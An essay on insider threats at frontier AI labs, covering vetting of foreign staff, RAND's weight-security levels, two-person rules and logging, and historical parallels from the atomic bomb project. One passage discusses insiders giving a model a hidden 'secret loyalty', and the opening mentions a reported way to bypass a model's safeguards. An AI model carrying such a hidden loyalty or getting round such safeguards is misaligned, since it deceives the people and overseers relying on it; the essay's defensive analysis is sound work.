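The foreign employees lost access because of a dispute in which the government's stated concern was customers rather than staff. Amazon had warned that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the administration said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

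On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with approved organisations and their foreign staff, from the controls on Mythos 5 only, and reserved the right to change the terms. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. The episode lasted 18 days, but the government could send a similar letter about another model. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

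Later federal measures have focused on matters other than vetting. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. After the Force's first meeting, Clayton called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities". The committees described in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* deal with incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. But Clayton's office oversees the clearance system, and another of the Force's leaders heads the government's personnel agency, so the Force would be well placed to propose vetting for labs.

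The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that it will coordinate investigations and prosecutions, including of foreign states that misuse AI. Gottheimer's bill, introduced five days later, would require government reviews of powerful models but does not address the loyalty of the people who build them.

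### The foreign researchers whom a citizenship test would exclude

A rule that only citizens may work on the most advanced models would be simple to apply, but American labs would lose many of their best people. Just Security cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72% worked at US institutions.

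Neither figure measures how many lab employees a citizenship requirement would exclude. "Foreign-born or foreign-educated" includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad, and the labs do not publish the nationalities of their staff. The share of non-citizens among the researchers CSET counted must be lower than 70%, but it could still be large. Employees who lost their jobs because of the requirement could take their skills, and much of what they had learned about the lab, to China or another competitor.

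Supporters of tighter rules can reply that a foreign government has more ways to put pressure on its own citizens, especially if their families still live there. The advocacy group Humans First wants more scrutiny of foreign staff. Its chair, Amy Kremer, argues in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a spy could gain valuable information about a lab's plans and partners without stealing a whole model.

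One current case gives less support to either side of the debate over citizenship tests than it seems to. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room, and he has pleaded not guilty. He is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States, according to Mint. Export law generally treats permanent residents like citizens, so a lab that restricted only "foreign persons" in the legal sense would have treated him as an American. A strict citizenship test could have excluded him, but a test for access to model weights would not have controlled access to the building, which is all a person needs to plant a device there.

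Suppose that each year a citizen has a 0.1% chance of betraying a lab and a foreign national has a 0.2% chance. These rates are invented for illustration. If 1,000 people have access and 400 of them are foreign, the chance of at least one betrayal in a year is 75%. Replacing all 400 with citizens lowers it to 63%. Cutting access to 50 people, with the same mix of nationalities, lowers it to about 7%. Unless the difference between the groups is very large, the number of people with access matters more than their nationality.

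Just Security proposes that labs vet staff according to what they can access. Labs would adopt technology control plans, which defence contractors and chipmakers already use to govern foreign employees' access to controlled technology. Most staff would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests involving weapons or cyberattacks would answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain countries. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo vetting close to that for a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, factors from Directive 4 and continuous checks.

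The plans would also need to change for AI. A defence contractor can log who opened a file, but an AI model can produce controlled information on request, even if no file containing it existed before. The article therefore recommends logging employees' prompts to an internal model and its outputs.

American rules offer precedents for vetting foreigners without excluding all of them. Arms-export rules allow some transfers to foreign employees after a check of their contacts. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins can employ foreign scientists who pass a federal security check, although the law bars many nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism.

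Nationality still affects the decision under graded vetting. A researcher with parents in Shanghai will face more questions than one with parents in Ohio, even if both have behaved impeccably. Chinese nationals would also need individual licences for some controlled work, and American policy is to deny them licences for military technology. Just Security accepts that labs may have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests.

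The proposal also raises a fairness problem. To avoid showing candidates a counterintelligence assessment, the government would keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. An applicant for a clearance receives a statement of reasons and can appeal. The article provides for neither, so a researcher might lose a post because of a mistake they had no chance to correct.

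## The case for safeguards that do not depend on any one person

Some trusted specialists will fail, no matter how strong their professional norms or how thorough the vetting. People who hold the third position want labs to arrange the work so that one person's betrayal or mistake cannot cause a disaster. Their argument holds even if nearly all specialists are honest, because a thief only needs to copy a model's weights once.

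Most of the experience behind this view comes from outside AI. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws ten lessons for managers of nuclear sites from failures at intelligence agencies, banks, military bases and elsewhere. It reports that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

### How insiders have defeated security

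The first lesson is not to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. Diamond mines and casinos expect some of their employees to steal. But organisations that see their staff as a carefully screened elite have reasons to praise their loyalty, and managers can come to rely on that loyalty. AI labs recruit from a small pool of highly paid experts and probably run the same risk of relying on it.

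In 1984 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, received death threats after a crackdown on Sikh separatists. Her security staff brought in more guards, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she could not claim to be secular while removing one community from her house. That October two Sikh guards killed her, one of whom had served her for years. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for political reasons. But the officials' plan would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect. A rule against leaving any guard alone with her might not have saved her, since the two men acted together.

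Bunn and Sagan's second lesson is that background checks do not solve the insider problem. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Criminals can also coerce honest people. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves forced the managers to help them steal £26 million by kidnapping their families. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him.

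Managers often miss or ignore warnings. In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% had already worried a supervisor or colleague. 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or dispute.

Staff also bend security rules that get in their way. At Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium, managers of the guard company told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The company earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in such exercises. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the site and hammered on the wall of the building that held the uranium. A new alarm system had produced so many false alarms that the guards no longer checked every one.

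Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which security failed, so their guide explains how insiders succeed but gives little idea of how often they try. They describe serious insider problems as relatively rare. The case for strong precautions, both at nuclear sites and for the most capable AI models, depends on how much damage a single successful insider could do.

### Limiting what one insider can do

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access to a model's weights. Most work on a model does not require reading its full weights, according to a RAND report (2024) that drew on interviews with more than 30 experts. A lab can let researchers use a model through software that returns results but does not let them copy the weights.

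RAND also suggests limiting how much data can leave the system. In one of its examples, a researcher is allowed to take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to copy a 1,000-gigabyte model. RAND advises a large safety margin, because a thief might find a compressed or partial copy useful.

A lab could apply the two-person rule to actions such as copying the weights to a new data centre or changing the code that protects them. The rule can stop a lone thief, and the second person may also catch an honest mistake. It also gives specialists some formal power, since either person can block the action by refusing.

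Compartmentalisation limits what each insider knows. Labs filter harmful material out of training data, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a paper on preventing secret changes to AI models, suggests giving different stages of the filtering to different teams. An insider on one team would then find it harder to work out how to get past all the filters.

Labs can also keep logs that accept new entries but do not let anyone edit old ones. A log can help investigators identify who stole a copy, though it cannot bring the copy back, and the prospect of being caught deters some people. Labs have to be careful about who can read the logs. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working at the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

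Bunn and Sagan warn against relying on any single measure. They cite a study in which researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tested, in about five minutes on average, without being detected by the usual inspections. Several layers of protection are much stronger, but only if they fail independently. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each layer, two layers reduce the chance to 1% and four reduce it to 0.01%. An insider who knows how all four work could have a much better chance.

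### The arithmetic of the two-person rule

If each person independently has a 0.1% yearly chance of betraying the lab, as in the earlier examples, cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 lowers the chance of at least one betrayal from 63% to about 5%. If a theft requires two people, at least two of the 50 have to go bad in the same year. To find the chance of that, we subtract from 1 the chance that nobody does and the chance that exactly one person does:

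1 − 0.999^50 − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49 ≈ 0.12%

| People with access | At least one goes bad | At least two go bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

The two-person rule works best in a small group. Among 1,000 people, there is a 26% chance that at least two turn malicious in the same year. They would still have to find each other, though, and approaching the wrong colleague could expose them.

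Independence is again a poor assumption, because a thief can recruit a friend and a foreign intelligence service can approach several members of one team. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes in which about 10% involved more than one insider. If the same share applied to betrayals at a lab where 50 people have access, the chance of a conspiracy in a given year would be a tenth of 4.9%, or about 0.5%, which is four times the figure in the table. The true chance could be higher still, because a two-person rule gives a thief a reason to look for a partner.

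Many security experts underestimate the danger of insiders working together. In a survey of nuclear security experts that Bunn and Sagan cite, most thought a single insider was a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

The rule can fail even without a conspiracy, because people tend to approve a trusted colleague's request without checking it. If the second person does this half the time, a lone thief among the 50 would succeed half the time. The yearly chance of a theft would then be about 2.5%, roughly 20 times the figure for two independent traitors. A lab that adopts the rule should therefore worry at least as much about careless approvals as about conspiracies.

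### RAND's five security levels

RAND sets out five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. A lab at any level should also have implemented the measures of all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of staff have access, and the lab logs who uses the weights |
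| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | None aimed at insiders, but logs that nobody can edit and weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Limits on the number of people with access, two-person approval of sensitive code, regular screening |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
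| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone with physical access, weights mostly kept off any outside network |

RAND doesn't include insiders among the threats that security level 2 (SL2) should stop, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders. It allows no more than 100 people to run their own code on the model weights, with a limit on what they can take out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Staff with access to the weights also go through extensive screening every six months, so RAND treats vetting as one part of the system.

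Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed much less about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that anything could seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states.

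RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist, and labs would probably need help from national security agencies.

The levels cover only the theft of model weights. A lab at SL3 might still be poorly protected against an employee who asks a helpful-only version of its model for help with a cyberattack. RAND's report also excludes sabotage.

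### What the labs say they do

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the dangers of its models. Its ASL-3 Security Standard, which applies to models above a certain level of capability, previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it required the company to protect against. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover both sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. The company could then meet its own standard without being able to stop a skilled employee acting alone.

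Anthropic rewrote its policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that security must now protect against insider threats. He adds that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4.

A recommendation to the industry commits Anthropic to less than a promise about its own security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has separate chapters for industry recommendations and the company's own safety roadmap. It also provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. Such reviews could be valuable because outsiders cannot learn from a published policy how many employees can copy a model.

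OpenAI has relied partly on secrecy between its own teams. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was using "information tenting", a form of compartmentalisation that restricts knowledge of a sensitive project to an approved group. Staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the group before discussing the project in shared areas of the office, so the practice protected ideas as well as files.

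### Leaders as insiders

Most insider programmes are designed to catch employees who act against the wishes of their managers. Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives need particular scrutiny. Senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. They might use that power to give a model a secret loyalty, so that it works for one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone. Banerjee and Aarne believe current models lack the abilities needed for the most sophisticated form of secret loyalty, but may acquire them soon.

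Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as evidence that powerful executives without proper oversight can do serious damage. Those scandals show that company leaders sometimes deceive the public, but they don't show how likely an AI executive is to subvert a model. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and rate insiders in general as moderately likely. They also worry about junior engineers, who work directly on training and attract less attention than executives.

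A two-person rule gives little protection against a leader who can choose the second person. Suppose 20 people are authorised to approve an action, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request from the chief executive. The chance of approval is 10% if the chief executive has to ask one particular person, but 88% (1 − 0.9^20) if the chief executive can keep asking until somebody agrees. Asking repeatedly would be risky, though, because everyone who refused could become a witness.

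A two-person rule should name the second person in advance, and the chief executive should not be able to dismiss that person. Under RAND's SL3, copying the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. At SL4, RAND also wants the security team to have the authority to resist pressure from other parts of the company, and labs to vet investors and others with influence. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve the release of a new model, and that someone independently verify that the released model matches the approved one. A lab could require one of these approvals to come from someone who answers only to the board.

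### The costs of control

These measures slow research. At SL3, the security team has to review every sensitive action in advance, and RAND accepts that the delay may be significant. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a model to understand why it behaves as it does. Much of their popular software needs full access to the weights, and RAND notes that it does not meet the SL3 requirements. A lab that adopted SL3 overnight could therefore delay some of its safety research.

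Banerjee and Aarne write that many of the measures they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes", which discourage companies from adopting them. A lab that fears falling behind a competitor has a reason to delay them. They and RAND both expect better tools to reduce the lost productivity. If researchers can do nearly all their work through a secure interface, few of them will need direct access to the weights.

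A lab can also drop rules that do not help. Bunn and Sagan cite one expert's opinion that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. It is plausible that people who spend their day working around silly rules become less careful about important ones.

Strict controls also need people to run them. For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation, whichever is larger. At Anthropic's size that would be about 265 people. If each had a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a given year, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. Most could not copy the weights, but they would know more than other employees about how the lab protects them. In the database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

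A lab still has to trust specialists, but it can avoid trusting any one of them alone. The engineers who write the access software should need a colleague's approval to change it, and other people should check the logs. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially strong monitoring of those who know most about the defences. Vetting is most useful for this group, which is small enough for a lab to investigate each member thoroughly.

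Controls also need realistic tests, which are hard to arrange. Staff who know a test is coming may prepare for it, as the guards at Y-12 did, and a surprise test at a site with armed guards can endanger the testers. AI labs should find realistic testing easier, because they can ask trusted outsiders to try to reach the weights using an ordinary employee's account. RAND recommends such tests from SL3 upwards.

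### Secrecy and whistleblowing

Compartmentalisation can also hide misuse from colleagues who might report it. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that dividing up information lowers productivity and concentrates power among the few researchers who understand the whole system. Measures against leaks create a similar problem. At SL4, RAND recommends prioritising leak prevention over other organisational goals, but a lab that does so may treat an employee who contacts a regulator or journalist as a security threat.

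Secrecy can also weaken security. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. An FBI-led task force in San Diego had found emails between him and a foreign terrorist, but a separate office in Washington was responsible for the investigation. Each office thought the other was monitoring his later emails, and neither was. The Washington office looked only at his formal performance reviews, which were all positive, and did not speak to his colleagues, who had heard him defend suicide bombers. Bunn and Sagan attribute these failures to restrictions on sharing information, as well as to a cumbersome process for removing officers and a habit of moving difficult people to other posts.

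Labs can avoid part of this conflict by restricting access to a model's weights without restricting information about the model. RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 apply to people who can work directly with the weights or copy them. A lab could still tell thousands of employees what the model can do, who its customers are and which safety tests it failed, so many people could blow the whistle even though few could steal the weights.

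This does not work for secrets that a person can memorise. RAND observes that a model's architecture, the design fixed before training begins, is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Many more people need to know it than need access to the weights. A lab can protect such ideas only by limiting who learns them, as OpenAI's tents do. It can still tell other staff what a project is for without revealing how the technology works. It can also give someone outside the group, such as a board member or an independent inspector, the right to look into any project and speak to the people working on it.

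## What physicists did in the race for nuclear weapons

The race for nuclear weapons is the best-documented test of whether specialists' consciences can prevent the misuse of a technology. Physicists recognised the danger years before the first bomb, and at different times tried secrecy, private warnings, petitions, resignation and espionage.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up more nuclei. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, summarises Katja Grace's case study of Szilard. Grace could not establish whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and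 found that the patent did neither.

In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. The response was cool, according to *Scientists with a secret* (1976) by the historian Weart. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he had patented it to make money.

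In January 1939 Szilard learned in New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split, or fission, released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the bomb would work.

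Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. In his first letter, dated 2 February, he warned of bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments" and promised to cable if physicists in America agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

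The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. On 15 March, as they finished writing up their results, German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr, the most respected physicist in Denmark, agreed, though he doubted that the secret could be kept.

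Joliot-Curie refused. He replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, and then that he favored publishing. Smyth, in the US government's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributed the refusal to an American letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed credit for discoveries to get money for research on nuclear power. As far as the team knew, the plan came from two refugees with little standing, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Later that month, Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the subject.

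On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three others wrote to the German authorities. Official research followed in both countries.

Joliot-Curie had recognized that one refusal can wreck any voluntary agreement. If seven laboratories each have a 90% chance of cooperating and decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.9^7, or 48%.

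### Why secrecy succeeded in 1940

In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. At Columbia, Fermi and Herbert Anderson had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping the measurement secret, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret.

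German scientists later measured the same quantity and got it wrong, so they gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Grace concludes more cautiously, according to MIRI's summary, that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

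The secrecy still had gaps. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without noticing its connection with fission. Other scientists protested, including some in Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already begun asking journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled the publication of all American research on fission. The government took no part. At a meeting that April, an admiral had suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

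Breit succeeded partly because he needed only a few editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory. He also promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit, so they lost less by delaying publication. The timing also helped, because France was falling to the German army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

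The censorship shows that scientists can organise effective restraint without a government's help. But they only had to keep results from an enemy they feared, and American physicists were still free to build the bomb themselves.

### The physicist who left Los Alamos

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 that fear had largely gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, asked to leave.

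*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat published in 1985, traces his doubts to a dinner in March 1944. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat, writing four decades later, did not claim to remember the exact words. He had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt the project was betraying an ally.

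When Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed, the most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists together were a minority, and that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work. The physicist Nina Byers (2002) likewise finds in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue. Richard Feynman, who worked there, later said that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

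Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos showed Rotblat's superior a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented conversations in it, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. This secrecy prevented his colleagues from learning from his example and outsiders from reading his resignation as a warning.

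He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, moved into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. Even so, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

### Warnings to the government

Other scientists tried to reach the leaders who would decide how to use the bomb. In 1944 Bohr urged President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to consider sharing the technology with all nations, including the Soviet Union, as a basis for international control. Churchill angrily rejected the idea, and in September the two leaders signed a note against it. Szilard later tried to see Roosevelt with the help of a letter from Albert Einstein, but Roosevelt died in April 1945 before opening it.

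Szilard then took his memorandum to James Byrnes, whom President Truman had chosen as his next secretary of state. Szilard recalled that Byrnes expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union "more manageable". On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers reports that historians believe Truman made his decision later that day.

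Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made the best-known scientific objection. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that an unannounced attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed to prevent one. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They wrote that if Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could use the bomb against Japan with international approval.

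They also addressed readers who thought an agreement was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, they argued, the United States should delay its start by not showing other countries that the bomb worked, and use the time to build up its lead. They estimated that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just over four years after Hiroshima, so the scientists' estimate was close.

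Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering note. Byers says the note wrongly claimed that the report had left out two considerations, and suspects that Compton meant to weaken the report's effect. Compton also sat on the panel of four leading physicists that considered the proposal, with Fermi, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Within days the panel wrote that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Its members knew as much physics as the Chicago group but disagreed with it about Japan, the Soviet Union and the value of a warning.

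### The petition and the poll

Szilard next organised a petition. His first version opposed any use of the bomb, but he softened it to get more signatures. In the final text (*A Petition to the President of the United States*, 17 July 1945), Szilard and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and had rejected them. In a covering letter to colleagues at other sites (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), Szilard pointed out that people were condemning Germans for staying silent about Nazi crimes.

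The petition never reached Truman. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes what happened to it. Groves, who wanted the petition to fail, had insisted that it go through official channels, where each person who handled it could delay it. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, while the secretary of war was in Europe with Truman, and an assistant then filed it as secret.

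Few people could have signed the petition anyway, because compartmentalisation kept many workers from knowing they were building a bomb. At the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, military authorities stopped it from circulating. Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in.

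Groves was already looking for ways to act against Szilard. On the day of Szilard's covering letter, Groves asked Churchill's science adviser about a meeting with Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*), but he never found grounds for punishment. Most of the other signatories were junior and had less protection. The museum says few of them could continue weapons work after the war. Many could not get a clearance, and others still objected to the work. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found official lists that marked signatories as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the dates they left. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible but not proven.

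In July 1945 the Chicago laboratory also asked some of its scientists what the government should do. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
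| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

About 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use of the bomb. Only 13% ruled out military use. The most popular option is ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over open water or an attack on a naval base. Supporters and opponents of the bombing could each find some evidence for their view in these figures.

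The poll was not a random sample. Section chiefs showed the questions to some members of their groups, and about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled voted. But it is rare evidence of the views of scientists who did not write reports or sign petitions, and it suggests that few scientists, even in Chicago, shared Szilard's original complete opposition to using the bomb.

### Spies who also acted from conscience

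After Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's plan to share atomic technology, Einstein suggested that he and Bohr inform leading scientists in key countries themselves. Bohr refused because he thought they should respect wartime security rules. Two physicists at Los Alamos broke those rules and passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain. He began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941, after Germany invaded it, and continued after moving to Los Alamos in 1944. Soviet designers copied his description of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs later confessed that he had believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union destroy each other.

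Theodore Hall was 19 when he offered his services to Soviet agents in New York in the autumn of 1944, within weeks of Rotblat's decision to leave. He told them about implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes. Hall said decades later that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Neither he nor Fuchs spied mainly for money.

David Greenglass was an army machinist who made parts for the explosive lenses used in implosion. He shared the communist beliefs of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who recruited him. He accepted several hundred dollars for his sketches, which were much less valuable than the physicists' information.

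Vetting had missed warnings about two of the three, Fuchs and Greenglass. In 1934 a German consul told the British police that Fuchs was a communist, but British security officers discounted the information because it came from the Nazi government. The Americans then relied on Britain's assurances about him. Greenglass had belonged to the Young Communist League. Hall was so young that there was little for investigators to find. Security staff at Los Alamos also compiled a false file on Rotblat, and in 1940 Army intelligence had advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work. That advice, quoted in The New York Review of Books, wrongly called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German".

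Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. It did not save more because Soviet scientists could have designed a bomb themselves and had to wait for enough uranium and plutonium in any case. The spies' defenders argue that ending the American monopoly sooner made another nuclear attack less likely. Critics answer that the spies strengthened Stalin, and that nobody had authorised a few employees to decide the balance of power between two countries.

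Rotblat and Hall were both troubled by what the United States might do with the bomb after the war, but conscience led them to opposite actions. Rotblat stopped working on the bomb and kept its secrets, while Hall gave secrets to the Soviet Union, which built its own arsenal sooner as a result.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was first motivated by national loyalty. From 1972 he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that supplied a European uranium enrichment company. The company used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Khan offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Frits Veerman, a Dutch colleague, had warned their superiors about him, but this did not stop Khan, and Veerman later lost his job.

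Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan's network was also selling enrichment technology abroad, and its customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. He confessed on television in 2004 and later withdrew the confession. Both his skills and the documents he took mattered, because Pakistan still needed years of work to make the centrifuges run.

### Whether German physicists held back

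Germany also had able nuclear physicists, led by Werner Heisenberg, but it never came close to building a bomb. Some of the physicists later suggested they had held back on moral grounds. If that were true, it would be the most important case of restraint in the race.

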